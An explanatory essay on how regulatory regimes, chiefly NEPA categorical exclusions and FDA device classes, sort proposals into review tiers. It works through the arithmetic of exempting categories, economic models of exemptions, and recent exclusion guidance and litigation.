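# Risk tiers and categorical exclusions: how review regimes decide what to examine and what to let through

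## What tiered review is and how it can go wrong

Tiered review means sorting proposals by expected risk before studying them closely, then giving the riskier ones more scrutiny. Regulators use it in fields as different as construction and medicine, mostly because they receive far more proposals than they could examine in full.

Suppose a state highway department wants federal money to resurface a worn road. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions, which include paying for roadworks. But the job normally goes ahead without an environmental study. The Department of Transportation's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2026) exempt the resurfacing, restoration and reconstruction of existing highways if the work meets certain conditions. For instance, it must not take more than a minor amount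 of land or displace any home or business. The same regulations list new freeways among the projects that normally need the longest kind of environmental study.

A new kind of heart implant is treated like the freeway. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains that any device type not on the market before May 1976 starts in the highest risk class, whatever its real risk. A life-sustaining implant will usually stay there. Before selling the implant, its maker must convince the FDA that this particular device is safe and effective, which in practice requires clinical evidence from patients.

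A tier is a level of scrutiny that a regime assigns to a case before examining it in detail. The heart implant gets full review, the most demanding tier. The road repair falls in the exempt tier, where a case proceeds without individual advance review, though other duties may still apply. Most of the trouble with tiers arises because the regime assigns them before it knows the actual risk, which the review is meant to find out. Whoever sorts cases has to rely on a few visible features, such as the type of project, its size and its location.

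| Regime | Tier | Cases it is meant for | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA | Categorical exclusion | Categories of action that normally have no significant environmental effect | No environmental study, only a check for unusual features |
| NEPA | Environmental assessment (EA) | No significant effect expected but no exclusion fits, or significance unknown | Shorter study, which finds either no significant impact or a need for the full one |
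| NEPA | Environmental impact statement (EIS) | Significant effects reasonably foreseeable | Full study |
| Devices | Class I | Lowest risk | Usually no advance review |
| Devices | Class II | Moderate risk | Usually 510(k) clearance |
| Devices | Class III | Highest risk | Premarket approval (PMA) |

The reviews in the middle rows work differently, though they look alike. An EA is partly a check on whether the project is in the right tier, since it can end by sending the project up to an EIS. To get 510(k) clearance, a company instead shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The device classes match the routes only roughly, because some class II devices are exempt from the 510(k) step.

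A great deal of time and money depends on the tier. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, wrote in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Rule* (2020) that agencies generally took a few days to apply an exclusion, though some reportedly took up to six months. It found that the 1,276 impact statements agencies completed from 2010 to 2018 took a mean of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5. Congress has since set a two-year limit for most impact statements.

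### The two errors

A false exemption is a case that full review would have stopped or changed, but that was exempted or given a lighter review. A needless review is the opposite mistake, in which reviewers examine and delay a harmless case for no benefit.

The words "or changed" matter especially for NEPA because it is purely procedural. The FDA can refuse to approve a device, but under NEPA an agency that has studied the damage a project will do may still go ahead with it. The study prevents harm only if it leads to a different design or changes an official's mind. This makes needless reviews hard to identify. An assessment that ends in a finding of no significant impact may still have been useful, for example by leading planners to move a road away from a wetland. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for evidence of such benefits in *National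 Environmental Policy Act* (2014). It found mostly qualitative accounts, including some of design problems that were discovered during review and would have cost more to fix later.

False exemptions are even harder to count, because nobody carried out the review that would have exposed them. Some are also deliberate. Congress can write an exclusion into a statute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) notes that such an exclusion may cover actions with significant effects. In that case the sorting worked as Congress intended, and any objection is to the policy.

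Moving a boundary usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The Federal Railroad Administration, for example, has an exclusion for building stations, depots, parking facilities and similar structures. The project must fit local zoning, must not cause a major change in traffic, and must disturb less than about ten acres. If the agency raised the limit to twenty acres, harmless projects between ten and twenty acres would avoid an unnecessary study, but harmful projects of that size would also go unstudied. Lowering the limit to five acres would have the opposite effect. This happens because acreage is only loosely related to damage, and a small car park on top of something rare can do harm when a large one elsewhere does none. Moving the boundary avoids this trade-off only if the cases between the old and new limits are all harmless or all harmful.

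Better sorting can reduce both errors at once, as the highway exclusion shows. The category is broad, but a resurfacing job is no longer automatically excluded if the work is likely to harm endangered species, has an adverse effect on historic property or causes major traffic disruption, among other things. These conditions track harm more closely than the length or cost of the road would. In the railroad case, a twenty-acre limit combined with a bar on building in wetlands might well produce fewer needless reviews and fewer false exemptions than the ten-acre limit. But someone has to check whether there is a wetland, which is already a small review, and a regime that kept adding such checks would end up examining every case.

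Another reason to doubt that the trade is always one for one is that reviewing easy cases may take time away from hard ones. The FDA argues in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* that too much oversight of a device causes patients unnecessary cost and delay and draws FDA staff away from high-risk or novel devices. The Council on Environmental Quality makes a similar case in *Agency Categorical Exclusions*, where it says exclusions let agencies concentrate environmental analysis on the most important issues. If they are right, needless reviews of easy cases cause mistakes in hard ones, and exempting more cases could make the whole regime safer. But that depends on agencies spending the saved hours on the hard cases, and neither body gives figures to show that they do.

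### What an exemption leaves in place

Cases exempt from review are still subject to other rules. A device that needs no 510(k) clearance must meet every other requirement unless the regulation for its type expressly lifts it, according to the FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*. Manufacturers of most exempt devices must use a controlled manufacturing process, label the device properly, and register both the factory and the device with the FDA. MedDeviceGuide's *510(k)-Exempt in 2026*, a trade guide, notes that reporting duties also still apply. A few device types are also exempt from most of the manufacturing rules.

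These remaining duties are part of the reason for the exemption. The National Law Review reported that when the FDA exempted a list of about 70 class I devices, it judged advance review unnecessary partly because manufacturing rules and similar controls already provide assurance. An exemption can therefore become unsafe if the rules around it weaken, even if the device and the boundary stay the same.

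NEPA works the same way. Applying a categorical exclusion is the quickest way for an agency to comply with the act, and it has no effect on other statutes. The Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act apply to an excluded project as they would to any other, so a road repair that needs no environmental study may still need a water permit.

Advance review also differs from liability, which lets a court make someone pay for harm after it has happened. Review takes place early enough to prevent the harm.

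In NEPA law, "tiering" means relying on an earlier, broad study in a later, narrow one, not sorting cases by risk. An agency might first study the general location of a rail corridor and the choice between rail and road, and then rely on that study in a second document about the details of a single site. A "tiered EIS" is still an impact statement, and so still full review. The practice is fairly rare. Of the 1,326 assessments and impact statements for low-carbon energy and related infrastructure that Zapatka and Landau (2026) examined in *NEPA by the Numbers*, only 161 were either tiered or the kind of broad study on which a tiered one relies.

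### How many decisions take the exempt route

The great majority of NEPA decisions are categorical exclusions, but nobody knows the exact share. The best recent measurement also comes from Zapatka and Landau, who worked with the Clean Air Task Force, a nonprofit that promotes zero-emission energy. They examined roughly 32,000 energy-related reviews in a national laboratory's collection of NEPA documents, mostly from 2000 to 2025, and found that 91% were exclusions. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land.

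Those two agencies supplied nearly all of the 32,000 reviews, so the 91% mostly describes them. The collection's coverage of exclusions and assessments is nearly complete only for these two, and it is thin for other important agencies, such as the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. The share of exclusions also varies by agency. The Forest Service estimated that they made up only about three-fourths of its 14,574 analyses from 2008 to 2012, according to the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Costs, benefits of NEPA reviews tough to pin down*.

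CEQ's commonly used estimate is that categorical exclusions make up about 95% of reviews across the government. The GAO repeated that figure in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service gave it as "over 95%" in 2025. Agencies do not routinely count their exclusions or assessments, so the figure is only an estimate. It also fits poorly with CEQ's 2020 analysis, which put the annual totals at about 100,000 exclusions, more than 10,000 assessments and 176 final impact statements. By those totals, exclusions make up at most about 91% of reviews, and the exclusion and assessment totals came from reports dated 2011 and 2016.

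The data therefore support only a rough estimate of nine in ten, possibly more. The share has probably risen recently. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) says that agencies are using exclusions at a higher rate and have adopted 195 of them since the administration took office, but it gives no percentage. CEQ's current guidance to agencies, *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (Scarlett, 2026), puts the total at over 2,000 exclusions from more than 80 agencies.

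Even an exact share would reveal little about either error. A share of 91% would be consistent with nearly all federal actions being harmless, but also with agencies letting harmful ones through. Many exclusions cover office administration or research grants, and a single large pipeline can outweigh thousands of those. Zapatka and Landau found that solar projects with more generating capacity tended to get more intensive review, which is some evidence that agencies sort projects in the right direction. They also stress that their data show which tier an agency chose, not whether it chose well.

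Any tiered review regime has to answer four questions, which the highway regulations illustrate. The first is where to draw the line between projects that are exempt, such as resurfacing, and projects that need review, such as a new freeway. The second is what brings a case back to review after its category has become exempt. For highways, substantial controversy on environmental grounds is enough to require a closer look. The third is what to use as a proxy for risk when nobody has measured it. The regulations also exempt projects that receive less than $6 million in federal funds, though an inexpensive project can still do serious damage. The fourth is who decides. The Federal Highway Administration may sign an agreement that lets a state's transportation department apply the exclusions on its behalf, and that department is often the one that wants to build the road.

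## The arithmetic of exempting a category

A short calculation gives a first answer to where the line between exempt and reviewed cases should go. Let p be the chance that a case does harm if nobody reviews it, L the loss if it does, and d the chance that review prevents the harm. Reviewing the case then averts, on average, a loss of p × L × d. Let c be the cost of the review, including the cost of delay. Review pays when:

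p × L × d > c

If the average case in a category falls short of this threshold, the regulator does better to exempt the category. Even a dangerous case is not worth reviewing if reviewers would never spot the danger, while a fairly safe one may be worth reviewing if the review takes five minutes. Under NEPA, d must also include the chance that the agency acts on what it learns.

Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 proposed actions and can tell from the application form that 9,000 belong to category A and 1,000 to category B. Nine of the actions in A and 91 of those in B are harmful. Each harm costs $500,000, each review costs $2,000, and review prevents 80% of harms.

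Reviewing everything averts losses of 40,000 and costs 20,000, for a net gain of 20,000. Reviewing only B averts 36,400 and costs 2,000, for a net gain of 34,400. So the regulator does better by exempting A, although it knows nine harmful actions will go through. Review would have stopped about seven of them, at a cost of about 2,500 each, five times the loss each one causes.

With these figures, review breaks even when one action in 200 is harmful. The rate of harmful actions is one in 1,000 in category A and about one in 11 in category B.

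The same sums explain why many regimes have a middle tier. A quick check that costs 0.2 and prevents only 60% of harms would, if applied to all of category A, avert 2,700 in harm and cost 1,800. That is better than exempting A and much better than giving it the expensive review.

### One large loss

Now change one thing. One of the nine harmful actions in A will cost 50,000 instead of 500.

| | Category B | Category A | Category A with one large loss |
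|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmful actions | 91 | 9 | 9 |
| Total loss without review | 45,500 | 4,500 | 54,000 |
| Loss that review averts | 36,400 | 3,600 | 43,200 |
| Cost of review | 2,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Net gain from review | 34,400 | −14,400 | 25,200 |

Reviewing A now averts 43,200 in losses at a cost of 18,000, so the exemption is no longer justified. Harm is still as rare as before, at nine actions in 9,000. The large loss here is 50,000, but anything above 18,500 would be enough to justify review.

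This is a problem for any category that regulators define by how often harm occurs, such as NEPA's categorical exclusions, whose definition uses the word "normally". Both versions of category A would meet such a test, because 99.9% of the actions in each are harmless. But the break-even rule depends on the average loss, which can come almost entirely from one action. Here a single action accounts for 93% of the losses in its category.

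The regulator could respond by reviewing only part of A. Perhaps the large loss can happen only at sites next to a river, and 900 of the 9,000 sites are. Reviewing those 900 would cost 1,800 and avert at least 40,000 in losses, and the other 8,100 could stay exempt. Checking every site for a river would add only 900, at 0.1 per check. But someone has to know beforehand that the large loss depends on being next to a river.

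The rule also treats one loss of 50,000 as equal to a hundred losses of 500. Many people would disagree if the large loss were an extinct species or a dead patient. They could set L higher, which would further weaken the case for exempting A.

### Why small cases are usually the exempt ones

Most exemptions go to small firms or small projects, and economists have tried to model when that makes sense. Their models mostly cover firms that must obey a rule, not projects waiting for a permit, but both involve a similar trade-off between the cost of compliance and the harm it prevents.

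Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modelled a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they do to others. Collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. Firms differ in how much they have of a scarce resource, such as managerial talent. Brock and Evans found that if compliance has economies of scale, so that it costs a large firm less per unit of size, lighter requirements for small firms can be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, meaning that someone gains and nobody loses, but only under certain circumstances. They also found that tiering keeps inefficient small businesses operating and gives larger ones a reason to shrink.

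A simpler version comes from the law professor Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004). Suppose that complying with a rule costs a firm a fixed amount F plus an amount a for each unit of its size, and that the benefit of regulating it is b per unit. An exemption makes sense when F + a × size is greater than b × size, which is the same as:

size < F / (b − a)

If F is 600, a is 1 and b is 4, the regulator should exempt every firm smaller than 200 units. Bradford also tried curved cost and benefit lines and still found a size below which regulation is not worth its cost. This held even assuming that small firms do more than their share of harm.

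The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks to nothing as the firm does. That is plausible for a minimum wage, because a firm with fewer employees has fewer people to underpay. It is much less plausible when the damage depends on a project's location or design, as when a small car park is built on a rare habitat.

Exemptions also have running costs, as Bradford (2004) argued in a companion article, *The Cost of Regulatory Exemptions*. Someone has to write the exemption and enforce its limits, firms have to find out whether they qualify, and some will change their operations to qualify. The saving has to exceed these costs. In the original example, exempting category A saves 14,400, so the exemption isn't worthwhile if running it costs more than 1.6 per action.

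### Firms that shrink to fit

Brock and Evans assumed that the regulator can see each firm's type. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal regulation with exemptions*, dropped that assumption and got stranger results.

In Kaplow's model, firms differ in productivity but the regulator sees only their output. Every unit of output harms outsiders. Compliance lowers the harm per unit without removing it, and costs a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. Only firms that produce more than a threshold quantity have to comply. The most productive firms stay above the threshold and comply. Somewhat less productive firms cut their output to exactly the threshold to avoid having to comply. The least productive firms would have stayed below it anyway.

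Suppose the regulator slightly raises the output limit for exemption. Some firms that used to comply will cut their output to become exempt. They will make fewer units, but each will do more harm. A firm that made 100 units at a harm of 1 each might now make 40 at a harm of 2, and total harm would fall from 100 to 80. If the exempt units did a harm of 3 each, total harm would rise to 120. Firms already at the limit will expand, which adds to both their profits and the harm. The overall effect can be beneficial or harmful.

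So it is not always a defect when firms shrink to avoid regulation. Kaplow describes cases in which no firm complies but the regulation still does good, entirely because firms cut harmful output to stay exempt.

A higher compliance cost, c, always favours exemption under the simple rule but not necessarily in Kaplow's model, where the best exemption can be zero however expensive compliance is. When the exemption threshold moves, the firms that switch are those that were indifferent between complying at high output and avoiding regulation at low output. What such a firm saves in compliance costs, it loses in profits from the output it gives up, so the two cancel. Compliance costs still influence which firms switch, but the direction of that effect can't be predicted in general.

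The model assumes that prices are constant, that firms pay any costs the government incurs, and that every exempt unit does the same harm. It therefore suits steady pollution from many small factories much better than a category in which one unit causes a disaster. It is still a good reason to distrust the common argument that a burdensome rule needs a generous exemption.

### Low risk as low priority

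Regulators rarely calculate any of this. More often they rank their work by risk and start at the top, an approach called risk-based regulation. Baldwin and Black (2016) recount that it has been central to the British government's regulatory policy since 2005. For an earlier paper, *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012), they worked with the environmental regulators of England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and Ireland to study the bottom of the ranking.

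They argue that "low risk" in practice means "low priority". An agency ranks each site against its other sites and its own objectives, so an activity can be low risk for one agency and high risk for another. The officials they studied agreed that dry cleaners and septic tanks were low risk, but disagreed about peat harvesting and even coal-fired power stations.

Black and Baldwin distinguish two kinds of risk that are both labelled "low". An inherently low risk cannot cause intolerable harm even if nobody controls it. A net low risk could cause intolerable harm, but good management makes that unlikely. In the break-even rule, L is small for an inherently low risk, while for a net low risk L may be large and only p is small. Most of the field officers in their survey classed their low-risk sites as net low risks.

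That finding matters because p can change after the regulator stops inspecting. Managers may become complacent or leave, and Black and Baldwin note that fewer inspections may themselves weaken a firm's controls. A site can also become more dangerous for ordinary reasons, such as waste piling up where it used to move through quickly.

Their grid sorts low risks along one axis by whether they are inherent or net, and by whether they are stable or liable to change or build up. The other axis sorts firms by how willing and able they are to comply. A willing, capable firm gets light-touch regulation for every type of low risk, while an unwilling firm with an unstable net risk gets intensive attention. Exemption without registration suits stable, inherently low risks but suits other risks poorly, because a regulator that does not know where its exempt sites are will struggle to notice changes.

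The grid assumes that the harms in the low category are fairly well understood and mostly reversible. It also requires the regulator to judge each firm's attitude, which costs money, so Black and Baldwin suggest classifying by sector and letting local officers depart from the default. They tested the framework in workshops with two of the agencies, which provides some evidence that officials can use it, but not that it prevents harm.

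### Where the inputs go wrong

Regulators must estimate p from past cases, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. If the original category A produced, besides its nine ordinary harms, a loss of 50,000 once in every 25,000 actions, reviewing it would just break even. A regulator that had watched 9,000 actions would have about a 70% chance of never having seen the large loss. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 25,000, it would need to see about 75,000 actions without such a loss.

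Reviewers can also judge risk by whether an action has any way to cause harm. Nobody needs records of 75,000 office chair purchases to know that buying a chair will not drain a wetland, because there is no way it could. This reasoning works well for inherently low risks, but it does not support exempting a category when the only evidence of its safety is that nothing has gone wrong so far.

The calculation also adds up losses as if each action stood alone, but some harms depend on how many others are doing the same thing. A single septic tank poses a trivial risk to a lake, but Ireland has more than 300,000 of them, and Black and Baldwin report growing contamination of groundwater, lakes and rivers from badly built and badly sited ones. Similarly, when thousands of farms each wash a little effluent into a stream, a regulator that assesses risk site by site will find every farm safe, even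 though the practice as a whole poses a very large risk.

*The One Percent Problem*, a 2011 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, deals with the legal form of this mistake. Exempting small contributors can be efficient, and the argument for it appeals to people partly because they tend to ignore small numbers. But some problems can be solved only by regulating small contributors, and a series of reasonable-looking exemptions leaves those problems unsolved.

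Reviewing each septic tank separately would not catch the build-up of pollution either, since each tank would pass. A better remedy is a general rule that every owner must follow without applying for anything, which is how Scotland handles some water pollution. Accumulation is therefore mainly an argument against leaving exempt cases with no duties at all. Someone still has to check whether the rule is working, for instance by sampling the river downstream.

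Applicants respond to the boundary too, so p in an exempt category may rise once the exemption exists. In the worked example, if applicants relabelled 37 of the 91 harmful actions in B to fit into A, reviewing A would become worthwhile. The best reply, from Kaplow, is that an applicant who actually shrinks a project to qualify may also make it less harmful. But an applicant who splits one project into several, or just describes it differently on the form, does the same damage as before.

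Limited staff attention, however, favours exemption. The example assumed that review prevents 80% of harms no matter how many cases the staff handle. Suppose instead that staff reviewing all 10,000 actions had so little time for each that they prevented only half of the harms. In the original example, the net gain from reviewing everything would then fall from 20,000 to 5,000, while reviewing B alone would still gain 34,400. With the large loss in category A, reviewing everything is still better than reviewing B alone if it prevents more than about 55% of harms.

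Scarce staff can also distort the ranking. Black and Baldwin note that a regulator may label only as many risks "high" as it has the resources to manage. The exempt tier then contains the cases the regulator could not afford to review, which need not be safe. A defender of the exemption can answer that a regulator with a fixed budget should still spend each hour where it averts the most loss, and that if worthwhile reviews go undone, the regulator needs a larger budget. That is true, but the regulator should then describe those cases as unaffordable to review, not as safe, because a larger budget would be a reason to review unaffordable cases but not safe ones.

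### Rules and case-by-case judgement

A category is a kind of rule that is easy to apply because it ignores most of the facts about a case, but this leads to errors because some of those facts occasionally matter. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases it should cover. An over-inclusive exemption produces false exemptions, and an under-inclusive one produces needless reviews. The exemption for A in the original example is both, because it lets nine harmful actions through and leaves 909 harmless ones in B subject to review.

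The alternative is to judge each case on its own facts. In the example, a perfect judge who reviewed only the 100 harmful actions would achieve a net gain of 39,800, compared with 34,400 from exempting A and reviewing B. Judging case by case could therefore add at most 5,400, or 0.54 per action. If judging a case costs more than that, the crude category is better, even with its mistakes.

If category A contains one large loss, a perfect judge would gain 79,400, while the best result using the crude categories is 59,600, from reviewing everything. Good judgement is then worth up to 1.98 per action, almost four times as much as before. So categories are most defensible where the cases inside them could cost similar amounts, even if they differ in other ways.

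Officials make mistakes, and only the applicant knows much of what they need to know. A rule fixed in advance cannot use that private knowledge, whereas an official deciding case by case can ask for it. But applicants who know their answers and behaviour will affect the decision have a reason to adjust both.

Discretion to grant exemptions also exposes regulators to pressure. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) is named for decisions that lift or limit a legal duty, such as waivers and exemptions. It argues that these decisions can spare firms needless burdens and save agencies money, but that too much freedom to make them can give business undue influence over the law. *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation* (Kuwayama and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, discretionary exemptions can benefit society if the regulator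 is fully informed and well-meaning, but a regulator that industry has captured, or that cares only about its own district, can use them to allow too much pollution.

The same researchers explained in Resources magazine that exemptions are most likely to help when the rule is very inflexible, for example when it sets one emissions limit for very different polluters. When the rule already accounts for the relevant differences, officials have less to correct by using their discretion, but they could still abuse it.

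## How a category of actions is excluded in advance

An agency that wants to stop reviewing some kind of action case by case has to make one decision about all such actions, including ones nobody has proposed yet. Suppose an agency manages dry federal land and keeps receiving requests to bury fibre-optic cable beside its roads. Its staff have written 60 environmental assessments of these requests, all of which ended in a finding of no significant impact, and they would like to stop writing them.

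Scarlett, who chairs CEQ, set out the current procedure in the guidance of April 9, 2026. The agency first compiles a written record of the data and reasoning behind its view that such actions normally have no significant effect. It sends the draft exclusion and the record to CEQ, which typically takes 30 days to review them. This is a consultation, and the guidance mentions no power for CEQ to refuse the exclusion. The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, saying where to find the record. NEPA does not require the agency to invite public comment, though another law might.

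The wording should be plain enough for staff, applicants and the public to tell what the exclusion covers, and it should state any limits. Scarlett's examples of limits include "less than one mile in length" and "in previously disturbed areas". The cable exclusion might cover up to a mile of cable in ground already dug up by roadworks. Past assessments can show where a limit belongs. If a handful of the 60 assessments had found significant effects, all from cables that crossed streams, the agency could leave stream crossings out of the exclusion. Limits on size are cruder, and European Union law restricts how far countries may exempt projects by size alone.

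Once the exclusion is in force, an official who receives a request checks that it fits the wording, looks for extraordinary circumstances, and can then approve it without an assessment. Under the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), officials must document their use of only two of the department-wide exclusions, one for reducing fire fuel with prescribed burns and one for rehabilitating burnt land.

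### How the rules changed

Agencies have used categorical exclusions since the late 1970s, but for most of that time the rules for making them came from the White House rather than Congress. In 1977 President Carter ordered the White House Council on Environmental Quality to issue regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, and ordered agencies to comply with them. The council issued the regulations in 1978 and added guidance on categorical exclusions in 2010. Congress first defined the term in 2023, as a category of actions that an agency has determined "normally does not significantly affect the quality of the human environment".

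In January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), CEQ concluded that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies, and it rescinded all its NEPA regulations effective April 11, 2025. The April 2026 guidance, which replaced the 2010 version, has no legal force, so agencies now work from the statute, their own procedures and CEQ's advice.

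CEQ's former rule, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, required an agency to show that a category had no significant effect "individually or in the aggregate". The statutory definition lacks that phrase, and the 2026 guidance does not direct agencies to add up the effects of all the actions in a category. An agency still could, but one that looked only at single cases would miss cumulative harm like that from Ireland's septic tanks.

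Agencies also used to have to invite public comment on a proposed exclusion. Commenters may know local facts that agency staff don't, for instance that the ground beside a certain road floods every spring.

### What "normally" allows

NEPA does not define "normally". Scarlett reads it as "considerably more often than not", which means well over half the time. The guidance gives no percentage, but a category in which 80% of actions have no significant effect would seem to qualify, and one at 70% might.

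The table is based on 1,000 actions in each of several categories. It also shows roughly how well the check for extraordinary circumstances would have to work, assuming officials never hold up a harmless action by mistake.

| Share of actions with significant effects | Such actions per 1,000 | Number still exempt if the check catches 80% of them | Share the check must catch to get the rate among exempt actions down to 1% |
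|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 60 | 98% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 96% |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 91% |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 81% |
| 1% | 10 | 2 | None needed |

If one in five actions in a category has significant effects, officials must catch nearly all of those cases in a check that usually takes a few days. Safety then depends on that check, because the finding that the category is "normally" harmless gives very little assurance.

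The check is also poorly suited to that job because it screens for unusual features of a case. When a fifth of the actions in a category do significant damage, those actions may have no unusual features and may simply be bigger than the rest.

In the worked example of 10,000 actions, reviewing category B was clearly worthwhile because 91 of its 1,000 actions were harmful. But the other 909 were harmless, so under CEQ's reading of "normally", an agency could call the category normally harmless and exempt it.

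That reading has some merit. Congress wrote "normally", and a stricter standard such as "almost always" would bring back assessments for categories whose few bad cases are easy to spot. "Normally" also sets only a minimum standard. In a category such as routine office administration, the actual rate of bad cases must be close to zero, even though the word would permit a higher one.

Nobody knows what share of excluded actions across the government have significant effects, but even 1% of the roughly 100,000 exclusions a year would be 1,000 actions, nearly six times the annual number of final impact statements.

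### What counts as evidence

Agencies commonly support a new exclusion with past assessments of the same kind of action, but a finding of no significant impact is a forecast that staff make before work begins. Scarlett invites agencies to consider any data they have on what happened afterwards, but stresses in a footnote that they need not obtain new information to create an exclusion. The guidance gives no figure for how often agencies have checked these forecasts against actual effects. Since agencies do not routinely count their assessments, a government-wide figure would be hard to produce.

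The strength of the cable agency's evidence depends largely on how many of the 60 sites someone visited later. If inspectors visited all 60 and found no significant damage, the agency could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such projects cause any, provided the 60 were typical. If they visited ten and found none, that limit rises to 26%, which might still count as avoiding significant damage "considerably more often than not". If they visited none, the 60 findings show that staff kept making the same forecast but aren't evidence that it was right.

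Past assessments may also have made the projects safer. Suppose that a biologist working on one of the 60 noticed a tortoise burrow and the company moved the cable. Under the exclusion, the next company may build without a biologist checking the site. Scarlett says that if a finding depended on a protective measure, such as working only at a certain time of year, the exclusion should include the same limit. A change that the company made before staff wrote anything down is much harder to carry over.

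An agency can also justify an exclusion by pointing to a similar one at another agency. It has to explain why the actions are alike, and either copy the other agency's limits or explain why it doesn't need them. This saves work but may add little evidence, because any unchecked forecasts behind the other agency's exclusion also underlie the new one.

An agency can also rely on its staff's experience, outside experts and published research. The record should describe the experience of the staff and experts and how they reached their view. For actions with negligible effects, such as buying office chairs, a brief discussion is enough. Expert opinion is weaker support for a category that could do harm, particularly when the experts also run the programme that the exclusion would speed up.

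The timing of a new exclusion can matter too. When no exclusion fits a proposal, a bureau of the Department of the Interior may consider creating one and then apply it to that same proposal. Critics saw this as a way around the usual process, and the department responded by making explicit that the standard procedure for new exclusions still applies. Staff would still be writing the record for the exclusion while a project waited on the decision.

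### A logging exclusion with no limit on acreage

In 1992 the Forest Service excluded work to improve timber stands and wildlife habitat, including thinning to reduce wildfire risk, from environmental review. Baumhardt (2026) reported in *Federal judge ends oft-used exemption to environmental review for logging* that the exclusion barred herbicides and more than a mile of new road but had no other limits, so an agency could thin any number of acres under it. The GAO found that the Forest Service had used it on nearly 2.5 million acres from 2003 to 2005.

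According to Inside Climate News' *Decades-Old Rule that Allowed Logging on Vast Swaths of US Land*, the Forest Service used the exclusion in 2021 and 2022 to approve three commercial thinning projects covering 29,000 acres of one national forest in southern Oregon. Conservation groups sued, and on January 13, 2026, Judge Michael McShane of the federal district court in Oregon set aside the three approvals and struck down the exclusion nationwide for future use. Projects with full approval and contracts already under way could continue.

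McShane reasoned that the record did not show that the Forest Service had considered the effects of thinning "at any scale, commercial or otherwise", so the court could not find that the agency had made a reasoned decision. The Forest Service had argued that its scientists know best practice and that the exclusion helped it avoid litigation. The American Forest Resource Council, an industry group, objected that such lawsuits take proven tools away from people trying to protect communities from fire.

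The ruling establishes that the Forest Service relied on an exclusion for more than thirty years without having shown why the actions it covered were normally harmless. It does not establish that the thinning did significant damage, or that thinning fails to reduce wildfire. The road limit was no substitute for an acreage limit, because a project can cut a great deal of timber from existing roads. The Fix Our Forests Act, a bill before the Senate at the time of the ruling, would raise a separate cap on thinning under an exclusion from 3,000 acres to 10,000, which is generous but still limits the acreage.

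### Revising and removing an exclusion

An agency can revise an exclusion through the same steps it uses to create one, with more evidence for bigger changes. An editorial correction may need only an explanation in the public notice, while a change that extends the exclusion to more actions needs a fuller record. To remove an exclusion, the agency explains its reasons (the explanation can be brief), consults CEQ and publishes a notice.

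In Scarlett's examples, an agency might widen an exclusion or lift a numerical limit, such as a maximum of 20 miles, if experience supports the change. It might remove an exclusion because nobody uses it, because the agency's legal powers have changed, or because NEPA no longer covers the action. None of the examples involves an exclusion that turned out to let damage through, although an agency could remove one for that reason.

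An agency may remove a categorical exclusion because the actions it covered no longer need any NEPA review. WilmerHale's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* (2026) notes that the Agriculture Department dropped the Forest Service's exclusion for renewing ski area permits as obsolete, since Congress had exempted such renewals from NEPA altogether.

Experience under an exclusion is also weak evidence that it is safe. Every project had an assessment before the cable agency adopted its exclusion, but none has had one since. Unless someone inspects finished trenches, staff will learn only about damage bad enough for somebody to complain. If they later propose raising the limit from one mile to 20 because there have been no problems, there may have been problems that nobody looked for. Inspecting a random sample of exempt projects would fix much of this at modest cost.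 The guidance does not recommend or require such inspections, and it sets no date for re-examining old exclusions.

### Borrowing from other agencies

Since 2023 an agency has been able to skip most of this by adopting another agency's exclusion. It identifies the exclusion, consults the agency that created it on whether the new use is appropriate, tells the public which exclusion it plans to use, and documents the adoption. It does not have to consult CEQ, and Scarlett cautions agencies against adding a public comment requirement. Under the guidance, agencies are also to adopt a suitable exclusion, where one is available, before creating their own.

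The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* (2026) describes the Categorical Exclusion Explorer, an online database that CEQ promoted with the guidance. An agency can use it to search more than 2,000 exclusions from over 80 agencies.

The Department of the Interior made the best case for borrowing exclusions when it answered a commenter who thought it far too sweeping to let each of its bureaus use every other bureau's exclusions. Interior argued that an action's effect on the environment doesn't depend on who carries it out. If burying a mile of cable by a road is harmless when one agency approves it, the same work in the same sort of place is harmless when another agency approves it, and a second study would waste money. If the action differs, the exclusion doesn't apply. Interior added that its bureaus share one procedure for spotting extraordinary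 circumstances and can easily ask each other questions.

This argument works if the wording captures everything that made the action harmless, which it often may not. The invented agency works in dry country, where a trench beside a road does no harm. If its exclusion is worded only as "up to one mile of buried cable beside an existing road", an agency that manages coastal marsh could adopt it, and the trench might then drain the ground on either side. The original staff had no marshes, so they had no reason to write "except in marshes". The borrowing agency's main chance to discover this unwritten condition is when it consults those staff, and its last chance is when it checks each case.

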